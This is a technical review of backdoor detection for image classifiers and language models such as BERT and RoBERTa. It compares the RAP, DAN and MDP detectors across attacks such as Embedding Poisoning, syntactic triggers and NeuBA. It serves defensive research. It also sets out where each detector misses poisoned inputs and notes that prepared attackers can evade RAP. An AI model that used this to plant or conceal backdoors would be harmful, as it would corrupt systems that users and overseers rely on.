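Universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these dominant labels and suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. According to *FG-UAP* (2022), the most common new label is the one the model gives to the perturbation alone.

A clean image that already has the favoured label will probably keep it when the perturbation is added. Suppose a pattern makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label everything "frog". Clean images from the nine other classes change label and pass, but the detector flags every clean frog, which is 10% of clean images. To bring the false-positive rate below 10%, the pattern would have to change the label of clean frogs while still making the classifier label other images "frog".

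The false-alarm rates of 9.34% and 10.18% are close to what a single favoured class would produce. An average GTSRB class contains 2.3% of the images, so a smaller class could account for the 1.15%. A breakdown of false alarms by class would show whether this explanation is right, but Xue and colleagues do not report one.

The consequences are worse if the favoured label is the attacker's. This is plausible because the trigger creates a shortcut to that label. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) use this shortcut in *Universal Soldier* to scan whole models. For each class, they compute a pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, then refine it to concentrate on the most important pixels. In one backdoored model, the total pixel change was 4.49 for the attacker's class and averaged 53.76 for the others. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes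 in Latent Representation* (2025) also identifies the attacker's class by its unusually small perturbation.

These methods aim a pattern at each class in turn, whereas Xue and colleagues accept any change of label. Their pattern may still favour the attacker's class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which perturbing clean images tended to move them into that class.

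If the pattern leads to the attacker's class, clean images of that class and triggered images both keep their label, so the detector flags every image that the model assigns to that class. Its false-alarm rate would be about 10% over all ten classes but 100% within the attacker's class, where RAP's FRR is measured.

A rule that flagged every image the network assigns the attacker's label would closely match the results on the ten-class datasets. It would catch the triggered images on which the attack succeeded, 99.47% and 99.77%, and flag roughly 10% of clean images. High detection rates on these datasets therefore don't prove that the trigger resists the perturbation, because the trigger and the perturbation may push the image towards the same label. This explanation fits GTSRB less well, because the detector flagged 99.91% of triggered images although the attack succeeded on only 97.89%.

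A defender can check whether a pattern favours one class by counting the labels that clean images receive after it is added. If the pattern leads to "frog", clean frogs would keep their label and be wrongly flagged. One possible remedy is to compute a second pattern that leads to a different class and flag only images that keep their label under both. Clean frogs would probably change label under the second pattern. Xue and colleagues do not test this remedy.

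Even without a favoured class, false alarms can vary widely between classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that a pattern changed 46% of labels on average for the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, but fewer than 20% in 77 classes and more than 80% in 37. A detector using that pattern would wrongly flag over 80% of clean images in each of those 77 classes.

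### Why a perturbation made for one image works less well

An attacker can usually change the label of a single image with a smaller perturbation by computing it for that image alone. Xue and colleagues tried three standard methods of this kind in place of the universal pattern, and all three performed worse. The table gives each method's lowest detection rate and highest false-alarm rate, in percent, across the three datasets.

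| Method | Lowest share of triggered images flagged | Highest share of clean images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 74.42 | 58.08 |
| DeepFool | 65.22 | 52.15 |
| PGD | 91.52 | 32.23 |
| Universal perturbation | 99.63 | 10.18 |

Such a method misses triggers because it looks for the change that most effectively moves an image away from its current label. A triggered image has the attacker's label mainly because of the trigger, so the perturbation targets the trigger. Once the trigger stops working, the label changes and the image passes as clean. Karayalçin and colleagues cite evidence that perturbing a triggered image in this way tends to return it to its original class. A universal pattern avoids the problem because the defender computes it from clean images, before seeing any trigger.

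This doesn't explain the false alarms. Perturbations made for individual images normally change the label of almost any clean image on an unprotected model. Rates of 32% to 58% suggest that the perturbations were too weak or that the search stopped too early, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the universal pattern.

### Perturbation strength

A stronger pattern changes more clean labels and so reduces false alarms, but eventually it also changes the labels of triggered images, which then go undetected. Strength therefore partly serves the same purpose as the detection threshold in RAP, but the defender has to choose it before computing the pattern. Xue and colleagues report only one strength for each dataset, so their results don't show at what strength the trigger would begin to fail.

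The perturbations had $\ell_2$ norms of 2.87 on Fashion-MNIST, 3.05 on CIFAR-10 and 2.44 on GTSRB. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change to a Fashion-MNIST pixel was about 0.10. The Fashion-MNIST trigger was four bars of ten pixels with an intensity of 0.15, so its norm was at most 0.95. The perturbation's norm was therefore about three times that of the trigger it was supposed to leave intact.

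*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) argues that universal perturbations carry features strong enough to dominate those of the original image, so length alone doesn't decide whether the perturbation or the trigger prevails. A triggered image with such a perturbation contains two dominant signals, and it keeps its predicted label if the trigger is the stronger one or if both favour the same class.

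### Trigger transparency, size, pattern and location

The detector also caught most triggers that were hard to see. The table shows the percentage of triggered images it flagged at four levels of trigger transparency, where 0% is opaque.

| Transparency | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 98.80 | 99.70 | 99.96 |
| 60% | 95.40 | 98.62 | 99.90 |
| 70% | 99.72 | 98.75 | 98.62 |
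| 80% | 99.37 | 96.30 | 99.07 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of missed images rose from 0.3% to 3.7% as the trigger became fainter. This agrees with *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024), which found that triggered images are harder to detect when the trigger has a weak effect inside the network. Fashion-MNIST showed no such trend, and its worst result was at 60%.

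Larger triggers were slightly easier to detect. Enlarging a square from 2×2 to 6×6 pixels raised the detection rate from 99.07% to 99.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.25% to 99.60% on GTSRB. On Fashion-MNIST, lengthening a bar from four pixels to eight raised it only from 99.65% to 99.75%. A 16-pixel square and a 7-pixel cross gave similar detection rates, between 98.2% and 99.5% on all three datasets.

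Differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance, since two tests of what seems to be the same GTSRB trigger, a 4×4 square at 80% transparency, gave detection rates of 99.91% and 99.07%. Xue and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these variations. Each variation requires a newly backdoored model and a new pattern, so the false-alarm rate could have changed too.

They did not vary the trigger's location, which could matter. They argue that the pattern mostly disturbs the parts of an image that determine its normal label, so it might disrupt a trigger placed over the main object more than one in a corner.

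### Triggers that cover the whole image or vary between images

Some attacks blend a faint picture into the entire image, and others, such as WaNet, warp each image slightly. Any perturbation will overlap a trigger that covers every pixel. Karayalçin and colleagues found that vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, detect a blended trigger through different features in different patches. A universal pattern could disturb many of these features at once, but the trigger might still work if enough of them remained.

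No published study appears to have tested the detector by Xue and colleagues on such triggers, but related methods give some indication of how it might perform. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how much confidence CIFAR-10 classifiers lost when the images or the model's weights were perturbed. With a fixed patch and a single target label, the loss differed greatly between triggered and clean images. When the attack changed each class to the next one, triggered images lost about as much confidence as clean ones, with both the patch and WaNet. This attack requires the model to recognise the original class, so the trigger can't simply override the rest of the image. Hou and colleagues report WaNet results only for this attack, so it remains unclear whether warping alone would defeat the test.

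In *Universal Soldier*, Xu and colleagues scanned 15 models with a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image and changes with each input. Their method detected the backdoor in all 15 and identified the attacker's target class each time, while two earlier scanners detected none. A universal perturbation can therefore expose the shortcut behind a varying trigger. However, they did not test whether individual triggered images keep their labels when perturbed.

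Newer tests suggest that label consistency is a less reliable signal in vision transformers. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors that compare a model's labels after degrading the image, multiplying its pixel values, or altering its patches. Against three attacks with patch triggers, these detectors caught 55% to 99% of triggered images but also flagged 18% to 65% of clean ones. A fourth attack blended its trigger across the whole image and targeted LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images in words. The detectors could not run on this attack because free text provides no class label to compare.

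## RAP's failures on fine-tuned models and syntactic triggers

The low error rates in the original RAP paper do not hold for every backdoored model. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested RAP against more attacks and found false acceptance rates from zero to 100%. Their team included two of RAP's developers, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the method. RAP did worst on some models that a user had fine-tuned after the attacker planted the backdoor. A 2024 study found that RAP caught almost no inputs whose trigger was a sentence structure, but it also caught few inputs with word triggers.

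### How DAN measures distance from clean data

Chen and colleagues ran these tests to compare RAP with their own detector, DAN (distance-based anomaly score). DAN leaves the input unchanged and examines the vectors computed by the model's layers. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers produces a vector for a special marker at the start of the text. Triggered texts tend to have unusual vectors in at least some layers.

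The detector works as follows:

1. For each layer $i$, the defender averages the vectors of the clean validation texts in each class $j$. This gives a centre $c_i^j$. The defender also computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which records how much the vectors vary around their centres in each direction.
2. For a new text $x$ with the vector $f_i(x)$, the detector computes the distance to the nearest centre:

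$$M_i(x)=\min_j\,\big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,\big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)$$

3. It subtracts the average distance $\mu_i$ of clean texts in that layer and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The defender calculates both from a fifth of the validation set, which step 1 does not use.
4. The text's score is the largest result from any layer:

$$S(x)=\max_i\,\frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

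This is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where clean texts vary a lot. Suppose clean texts have an average distance of 800 in layer 6, with a standard deviation of 50. A message at a distance of 1,100 scores 6 in that layer. If it scores below 1 in every other layer, its final score is still 6, and the detector flags it if the threshold is below 6.

DAN takes the maximum across layers because different attacks are detectable in different layers. On SST-2, the first six layers perfectly separated clean texts from those with a layer-wise poisoning trigger. With a rare-word BadNet trigger, the first layer was barely better than chance, but layers 7 to 11 separated the texts perfectly. A version of DAN that used only the last layer missed an average of 70% of triggered texts across four attacks, compared with 0.8% for the full method.

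DAN runs the model once per input, while RAP runs it twice. DAN also does not need to train a word, but it needs access to the model's hidden layers.

### Directly deployed models

The table gives RAP's FAR, in percent, on BERT models that the user deployed without further training. The defender allowed a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% on the validation data.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
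| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet, rare word | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| BadNet, sentence | 43.60 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| RIPPLES | 2.80 | 35.58 | 0.00 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 0.50 | 0.00 | 58.95 |
| Embedding Poisoning (EP) | 5.58 | 18.75 | 42.69 |
| Data-free EP (DFEP) | 2.74 | 26.89 | 8.20 |
| Average for RAP | 9.31 | 13.62 | 18.58 |
| Average for DAN | 0.51 | 3.12 | 9.47 |

RAP's average miss rate was lower than STRIP's and ONION's on all three datasets, and a few large failures account for most of it. RAP missed less than 3% of triggered inputs in ten of the 18 tests and more than 18% in six. It detected the rare-word BadNet attack reliably, but its results on every other attack varied widely between datasets. RAP caught every tweet with a RIPPLES trigger but missed over a third of the IMDB reviews with one. With layer-wise poisoning, it caught every review but missed most of the tweets.

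Six of these tests repeat combinations from the 2021 paper. The table compares the FARs, in percent, at the same 5% setting.

| Dataset and attack | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, rare word | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, sentence | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| IMDB, EP | 0.46 | 18.75 |
| Twitter, rare word | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Twitter, sentence | 0.03 | 1.56 |
| Twitter, EP | 0.09 | 42.69 |

The two studies' results roughly agree for BadNet but not for EP. Both studies used BERT-base and one trigger word per text, and EP succeeded about equally often in both, on 96% of IMDB reviews and practically all tweets. Either EP's triggers vary widely in robustness, or the RAP word varies a lot in quality between training runs.

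Results for EP and DFEP on Twitter suggest that the trigger affects how well RAP works. The classifier's score on clean tweets and ONION's error rates were identical for the two attacks, so they seem to have used the same classifier and trigger word and differed only in the trigger's embedding. RAP trains its word on clean texts, which do not use that embedding, so the RAP word should have been much the same in both cases. Yet RAP missed 43% of tweets with the EP trigger and 8% with the DFEP trigger. Both triggers succeeded on every tweet, so the attack success rate (ASR) could not be used to tell which was more robust.

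### After fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before deploying it. Chen and colleagues tested this with models poisoned on IMDB or Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned on about 7,000 clean texts from SST-2. They left out the rare-word BadNet attack because it no longer had a high success rate after fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR and RAP's FAR in percent, again at the 5% setting.

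| Attack | ASR, poisoned on IMDB | FAR, poisoned on IMDB | ASR, poisoned on Yelp | FAR, poisoned on Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet, sentence | 100 | 3.19 | 100 | 0.60 |
| RIPPLES | 99.89 | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 100 | 68.75 | 100 | 95.82 |
| EP | 99.85 | 16.07 | 100 | 99.78 |
| DFEP | 98.94 | 19.78 | 100 | 99.08 |
| Average | | 21.56 | | 79.06 |

On the models poisoned on Yelp, RAP's average FAR was higher than STRIP's (77%) and ONION's (57%). DAN missed at most 0.05% of poisoned inputs in each of the ten tests.

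Yang and colleagues had reported much better results for fine-tuned models in 2021, with FARs between 0% and 8.9% at an FRR of 1%. At the 5% FRR that Chen and colleagues used, RAP's highest FAR in Yang's tests was 3.2%, for a RIPPLES backdoor planted on Amazon reviews. STRIP did better in that test, missing 0.2% of reviews at the same FRR.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their choice of attacks. The 2021 fine-tuning tests covered only RIPPLES and sentence triggers. Chen and colleagues have four results for these attacks, and in three of them RAP also missed between 0% and 3.2% of triggered texts. In the fourth, RAP missed all triggered texts after the user fine-tuned a model with a RIPPLES backdoor planted on Yelp on SST-2. When the user fine-tuned such a model on IMDB instead, RAP missed 0.2%.

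The amount of fine-tuning does not seem to explain this contrast. IMDB has about three times as many training texts as SST-2, and its texts are about 12 times as long, so fine-tuning on IMDB should weaken a backdoor at least as much as fine-tuning on SST-2.

The bounds on the probability drop may also have differed. Yang and colleagues used lower bounds for fine-tuned models than for directly deployed ones. Chen and colleagues' appendix names "cf" as the RAP word but refers readers to the 2021 paper, which gives both pairs of bounds, for the other settings. If Chen and colleagues kept the higher bounds for fine-tuned models, the RAP word may have been strong enough to overcome weakened triggers. This could not explain the failures on directly deployed models, for which Yang and colleagues had used the higher bounds themselves.

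### Weakened backdoors

Chen and colleagues attribute the misses to backdoors losing their robustness. EP changes only one embedding, so its backdoor is weaker from the start, and fine-tuning alters the weights that respond to the trigger. The trigger then no longer overrides the rest of the text, so the RAP word lowers the model's confidence in triggered texts about as much as in clean ones.

An ASR of 100% doesn't show that a fine-tuned model's backdoor is still strong enough for RAP to detect, because the ASR measures only how often triggered inputs get the target label. If fine-tuning lowers a triggered message's "not spam" probability from 0.999 to 0.92, the attack still succeeds, but the RAP word can now lower that probability by as much as it typically does for a clean message.

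The results for layer-wise poisoning fit this explanation well. On the model poisoned on IMDB, RAP caught every triggered review before fine-tuning and missed 69% of them afterwards. On the model poisoned on Yelp, it flagged about 4% of both clean and triggered texts, as we would expect if the robustness gap had disappeared.

For three of the five attacks, however, RAP's FAR on models poisoned on IMDB was lower after fine-tuning. For RIPPLES, it fell from 36% to zero. The test texts also changed from long reviews to short extracts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't suggest that fine-tuning consistently makes triggers harder to detect.

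The highest FARs are also higher than a simple loss of the gap would produce. With EP planted on Yelp, RAP flagged 9.4% of clean texts but only 0.2% of triggered ones. If the RAP word affected both groups in the same way, it would have flagged about 9.4% of each. Two opposite explanations are possible:

- The trigger has weakened, and all triggered texts lose a similar, moderate amount of probability. Hardly any of them then fall among the clean texts with the smallest drops.
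- The trigger is still robust, but the detection threshold is negative, so the detector flags only texts that the RAP word makes the model more confident about. A triggered text that is already near 100% has little room to rise.

Chen and colleagues report only error rates, not the probability drops that would show which explanation is right, and they do not mention whether any threshold was negative. Too little training is another possible explanation. SST-2 has only about 1,000 validation texts, roughly half of them positive, so one pass in batches of 32 updates the RAP word about 16 times. In the replication by Shaik and colleagues, longer training greatly reduced the FAR.

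Fine-tuning can narrow the gap by accident. Both Chen and colleagues and *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) report that attackers who prepare for detection can also close the gap or evade RAP in other ways.

### Sentence triggers on other models

With a sentence trigger, RAP missed 93.5% of triggered inputs on RoBERTa and 76.1% on DeBERTa. It had also missed 43.6% with BERT on SST-2. Fine-tuning by the user can't explain the failures on the two newer models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, because the user deployed them directly. Against the BadNet attack, which used rare words as triggers, RAP missed less than 0.5% of triggered inputs on both newer models.

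| Attack | RAP, RoBERTa | RAP, DeBERTa | DAN, RoBERTa | DAN, DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet, rare word | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BadNet, sentence | 93.52 | 76.09 | 4.18 | 44.92 |
| RIPPLES | 0.00 | 17.51 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 0.00 | 10.60 | 0.00 | 7.4 |

The figures are FARs in percent at the 5% setting. Chen and colleagues also tested EP and DFEP on DeBERTa, where RAP missed 25% of triggered inputs for EP and 23% for DFEP. They left both out on RoBERTa because neither achieved a high ASR there.

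Low confidence in triggered texts probably did not cause RAP's failure on RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues ran STRIP with only 5% of the words replaced, so its score mostly reflects the model's initial confidence. RAP missed almost all texts with a sentence trigger, but STRIP missed only 7.6%, which means RoBERTa was more confident about most of these texts than about nearly all clean texts.

The reverse occurs with layer-wise poisoning on SST-2, where STRIP missed every triggered text but RAP missed only 0.5%. STRIP's failure means BERT was not unusually confident about any of these texts. A trigger can apparently resist the RAP word without producing extreme confidence, which supports the view that the robustness gap is real for that attack. It also means a defender can't infer from high confidence alone that RAP will work.

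It is unclear why sentence triggers caused such trouble. A trigger sentence such as "I have watched it with my friends three weeks ago" consists of ordinary words, so the model must recognise the combination, and the RAP word might interfere with that. But a similar sentence in much longer IMDB reviews gave a FAR of only 0.3%. A badly trained RAP word or a negative threshold would also fit the results.

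RAP has also performed poorly on a larger type of model. *LoRAGuard* (2025) describes a way to watermark LoRAs, small sets of added weights that adapt a model to a task. The owner plants a trigger whose effect can later prove who owns the weights, so someone trying to remove that proof would want to find the trigger. In tests on the language model Flan-T5-large, RAP missed a large share of watermarked inputs when its FRR was low.

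### Backdoors planted before the task is known

Chen and colleagues also tested NeuBA and a similar attack, BadPre. Both poison a general language model before users adapt it to a task. NeuBA trains the model to produce a preset output vector whenever a trigger is present, while BadPre trains it to fill in blanks near the trigger with wrong words. After a user fine-tunes the model, the attacker tries the planted triggers to find one that reliably produces the desired label.

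| Attack and user's dataset | ASR | FAR of RAP | FAR of DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuBA, SST-2 | 100 | 93.11 | 0.00 |
| BadPre, SST-2 | 95.60 | 46.63 | 0.45 |
| NeuBA, IMDB | 96.07 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that these triggers give inputs unusual vectors but no special robustness once the user has fine-tuned the model. This accounts for the two results on SST-2 but not for the near-perfect detection on IMDB.

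The difference may come from how NeuBA works. The attacker chooses the output vector in advance, but the user's training determines which label that vector receives and with how much confidence. The RAP word can lower the probability a lot if the vector is close to the boundary between two labels, but hardly at all if it is far from it. The two NeuBA tests also used different trigger symbols, which the attack ties to different vectors. RAP failed on the model with the higher ASR, so ASR again did not predict whether RAP would work.

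### Triggers made of sentence structure

A syntactic trigger is a grammatical pattern, such as "when …, …", rather than a fixed word or sentence. The attacker rewrites texts to follow the pattern, and these texts can use quite different words.

Yang and colleagues argued that RAP's reasoning also covers triggers that vary between inputs, if one treats each trigger as a draw from a range of possible triggers. But they treated the trigger as an addition to the text that stays intact when the defender adds another word. A syntactic trigger is the structure of the text itself, which an added word can change. If the defender puts the RAP word in front of "when", the text no longer opens with a subordinate clause, and the model may no longer recognise the pattern. The probability of the attacker's label would then fall, and RAP would classify the text as clean. Even if the pattern remained recognisable,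 the RAP word's trained embedding could disturb how BERT represents the words in the pattern, because BERT combines information from all the words.

In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested RAP on five sentence structures, using three versions of BERT and three datasets. RAP caught at most 1% of triggered texts in 43 of the 45 tests, and at most 8.3% in the other two. STRIP did somewhat better, catching at most 43% in any test.

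Their own detector gives some evidence of a robustness gap for these triggers. It replaces words that carry meaning with words typical of another label, but keeps punctuation, rare words and grammatical words such as "when" and "if". In one example, a sentiment classifier labelled both "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" and the altered version, "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain", as positive. The detector makes ten such versions of each text and flags the text if more than eight keep the label with a probability above 0.9.

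The table gives the share of triggered texts that each method caught with BERT-base, in percent.

| Trigger and method | SST-2 | AG News | DBpedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five sentence structures, RAP | 0–8.3 | 0–0.3 | 0.1–1.7 |
| Five sentence structures, word replacement | 94.3–99.4 | 88.0–99.7 | 95.1–99.3 |
| Rare words, RAP | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rare words, word replacement | 100 | 100 | 100 |
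| Fixed sentence, RAP | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed sentence, word replacement | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The word-replacement method's precision on SST-2 implies that it flagged roughly 7% to 14% of clean texts in the tests with syntactic triggers, compared with 1% to 6% for RAP. This difference in false alarms is too small to explain the gap in detection. The results suggest that a syntactic trigger can override even a large change in meaning, as long as the perturbation leaves the sentence structure intact.

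But these results do not show that the inserted word disturbs the structure, because RAP also failed on rare words and nearly all the fixed sentences. RAP had caught almost every rare-word BadNet trigger in the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, so something else probably went wrong here.

One possible cause is again a negative threshold. Li and colleagues ran RAP with the toolkit OpenBackdoor, where Cui and colleagues had found a similar pattern of errors. In most of the new tests, RAP flagged about 1% of clean texts and even fewer triggered ones, which is the pattern a negative threshold would produce.

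RAP caught every triggered text in only one test, which used a fixed sentence as the trigger on AG News, and this result fits the same explanation. RAP also flagged 74% of the clean articles in that test, about the share that a detector with a positive threshold would flag if it wrongly checked articles from every class. RAP itself may therefore have worked properly there.

That account does not explain every result. With rare-word triggers on AG News and the larger version of BERT, RAP flagged 75% of clean articles but no triggered ones. One of the attack's five trigger words, "cf", is also OpenBackdoor's default RAP word, which may have affected the outcome.

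A fairer test would start from a setup in which RAP catches rare-word triggers and change only the trigger. Researchers could also compare the RAP word with a neutral word inserted in the same position. If the neutral word also lowered the output probability for triggered texts, the insertion itself would be disturbing their syntactic structure. If only the RAP word lowered it, the word's trained embedding would be responsible.

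### A later retest of DAN

DAN also performed worse in later testing than its own paper reported. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested DAN, but not RAP, on BERT, BART and two larger language models, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. DAN missed an average of 77.5% of triggered texts on SST-2 and 48.4% across three datasets.

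Even with the same model and dataset, BERT on SST-2, DAN's FAR for rare-word triggers rose from zero in the tests by Chen and colleagues to 41% in those by Hu and colleagues. For sentence triggers, it rose from 0.3% to 96%. Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data instead of 10% and trained for five passes instead of three, but it is not obvious why either change should make triggered texts look more like clean ones.

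DAN detected syntactic triggers poorly on every model. On SST-2, it missed 70% to 96% of the texts with these triggers, so a defender who suspects one can't simply replace RAP with DAN. Hu and colleagues' own detector uses only the three layers that best separate the classes and adds a measure of how a text's vectors change from layer to layer. It missed 10% to 44% of the same texts.

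## Few-shot prompting and the masking test

RAP uses the defender's clean examples to train the RAP word and then to set the detection threshold. Yang and colleagues had at least 2,000 validation texts for each dataset. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, Xi, Du and colleagues gave the defender 16 clean examples per class, and RAP missed 18.6% to 93.1% of triggered inputs. Their own detector, MDP (masking-differential prompting), missed at most 10.9%. MDP masks words instead of adding one and flags the inputs this affects most.

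### Classifying with a prompt

A prompted language model classifies a text by filling in a blank. The user appends a phrase such as "the movie is ___" to a film review, and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The probability of the label "positive" is the sum of the probabilities of the words the user assigned to that label, such as "great". The user can search for a good phrase with only a handful of labelled examples. Xi and colleagues used DART, a method that replaces the words of the phrase with trained vectors that need not match any real word.

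The model was RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. The five datasets contained film reviews (SST-2 and MR), customer reviews (CR), subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ), and questions of six types (TREC). Average text length ranged from 10 to 24 words across the datasets. Four of the five attacks were BadNet with a rare word as the trigger, BadNet with a sentence as the trigger, layer-wise poisoning, and Embedding Poisoning. The fifth, SOS, is triggered only when several words, such as "friends", "weekend" and "store", occur together.

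The defender trained the RAP word with the usual bounds of 0.1 and 0.3 and set every detector's threshold for an FRR of 5%. The table gives the FAR in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

| Dataset | RAP | STRIP | ONION | MDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 51.0 | 81.8 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| MR | 49.4 | 76.0 | 29.4 | 5.3 |
| CR | 46.4 | 85.1 | 19.4 | 4.2 |
| SUBJ | 38.6 | 85.5 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
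| TREC | 59.5 | 77.0 | 41.8 | 4.9 |

Xi and colleagues write that MDP had the lowest FAR in every test, but ONION's was lower in three of the 25. In one of these, Embedding Poisoning on SUBJ, ONION missed 4.1% of the poisoned samples and MDP missed 10.3%, at similar FRRs.

### Did the small clean set cause RAP's failures?

Xi and colleagues blame the shortage of clean examples for the poor results of all three older methods. They did not rerun RAP on the same models with more examples, so the closest comparison is Chen and colleagues' tests on SST-2, which used about 1,000 validation texts and an ordinary BERT classifier. The table gives FARs in percent at the 5% setting.

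| Attack | RAP, 1,000 texts | RAP, few-shot | ONION, 1,000 texts | ONION, few-shot | STRIP, 1,000 texts | STRIP, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet, rare word | 0.6 | 64.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 98.0 | 87.4 |
| BadNet, sentence | 43.6 | 37.5 | 100 | 26.7 | 91.9 | 72.6 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 0.5 | 43.8 | 41.3 | 7.4 | 100 | 89.4 |
| Embedding Poisoning | 5.6 | 58.1 | 16.2 | 12.9 | 99.6 | 72.1 |

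STRIP and ONION did no worse with 16 examples per class, so the small clean set probably wasn't their main problem. RAP did much worse on three of the four attacks. The small clean set is a plausible cause, because RAP is the only one of the three defenses that has to train its perturbation. The prompted model could be another cause. Chen and colleagues found that RAP handled rare words and layer-wise poisoning almost perfectly on an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

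### What a 5% threshold means with 16 examples

With 16 clean examples of the protected label, each example is 6.25% of the sample, so the defender can't set a threshold with exactly 5% of the probability drops below it. The defender has to use the smallest drop or a value close to it, so the threshold depends on one or two texts. Suppose one unusual review loses only 0.01 of its probability while the other 15 lose at least 0.1. If the defender uses the smallest drop, the threshold is 0.01, and a triggered text that loses 0.02 passes as clean.

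If the threshold is the smallest of 16 drops, and new clean texts behave like the old ones, the chance that the true FRR exceeds $q$ is $(1-q)^{16}$. This chance is 44% for $q = 5\%$ and 18.5% for $q = 10\%$. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more examples.

| Clean examples of the protected label | Threshold | FRR on new texts, nine times out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Smallest drop | 0.3% to 17.1% |
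| 100 | 5th smallest | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th smallest | 3.9% to 6.2% |

RAP's actual FRRs in the 25 few-shot tests ranged from 0.1% to 15.2%, almost exactly the spread in the first row. Xi and colleagues say they averaged their results over five samples of clean examples, which should have narrowed the spread to roughly 2% to 10%. But on the three datasets with 2,000 test texts, every error rate is a multiple of 1/2,000, as it would be for a single run.

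Against the SOS attack on MR, RAP wrongly flagged 15.2% of clean texts and missed 58.9% of triggered ones. The RAP word must have separated the two groups poorly, because a badly placed threshold alone can't explain both error rates. The word's embedding in RoBERTa-large consists of 1,024 numbers, and 16 short texts are too few to determine most of them. Training can find a vector that brings all 16 drops within the bounds by exploiting the wording of those texts, but that vector may have little effect on other texts.

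Setting the threshold on the same texts that trained the word also biases the threshold, probably more so when there are only 16 texts. Holding back a fifth of them for calibration, as DAN does, would leave only three for setting the threshold. But the few-shot defender had a separate validation set of 16 texts per class, and could have trained the word on one set and set the threshold on the other. That would remove the bias but not the chance variation.

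Work on images also suggests that small clean sets hurt detectors more when the detectors have more to fit. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) attributes the low accuracy of several detectors to this. Two fine-tune a neural network on the clean images, and a third learns the normal range of vectors with, for example, 100 dimensions. *BaDExpert* (2023) compares three detectors given 100, 200, 400 or 2,000 clean images. With 200 or more, the paper's own method usually did best, but with 100 its AUC fell to 72.9% for a trigger blended into the whole image.

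### How MDP works

MDP avoids training a perturbation. It uses the clean examples as fixed reference points, which Xi and colleagues call anchors, and checks whether an input keeps its position among them when random words disappear:

1. The model fills in the blank for each clean example, and the defender stores the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary, not only the label words.
2. For a new text, the detector obtains the same kind of distribution $k$ and computes its distance from the distribution $a^{(i)}$ of each anchor:

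$$d_i=\sum_{v} k_v\,\log\frac{k_v}{a^{(i)}_v}$$

3. It replaces a random 20% of the text's words with a blank symbol, the mask, and computes the distances again.
4. It compares the two lists of distances using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the anchors are in the same order from nearest to farthest and −1 if the order is reversed.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with different random masks, 50 times by default, and flags the text if the correlation varies more than a threshold allows.

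For example, a spam message containing the trigger "mb" might be compared with four anchors, two legitimate and two spam. With "mb" visible, the message is closest to the legitimate anchors. The mask hides "mb" in about ten of the 50 copies, and those copies are closest to the spam anchors. If the other 40 copies have a correlation of 1 and these ten have a correlation of −1, the standard deviation is 0.8. For a clean message, masking might only swap two neighbouring anchors in ten copies. Those copies would have a correlation of 0.67, and the standard deviation across all 50 would be 0.13.

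### Why RAP and MDP flag opposite reactions

Both methods rely on the trigger controlling the output, but RAP flags inputs whose output probabilities change too little, while MDP flags those whose probabilities change too much. When RAP inserts a word, the trigger stays in the text and continues to override everything else. When MDP hides words, it sometimes hides the trigger, and the model's output then depends on the text's real content. A clean text usually has several words that point to the same label, so hiding a few of them should change the output less.

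STRIP flags texts whose output stays confident across altered copies, so a copy that loses the trigger makes detection harder. In MDP such a copy helps, because the score measures variation and the trigger therefore has to survive in some copies and disappear in others. Xi and colleagues found that a low masking rate hides the trigger too rarely, while a high rate also changes the meaning of clean texts.

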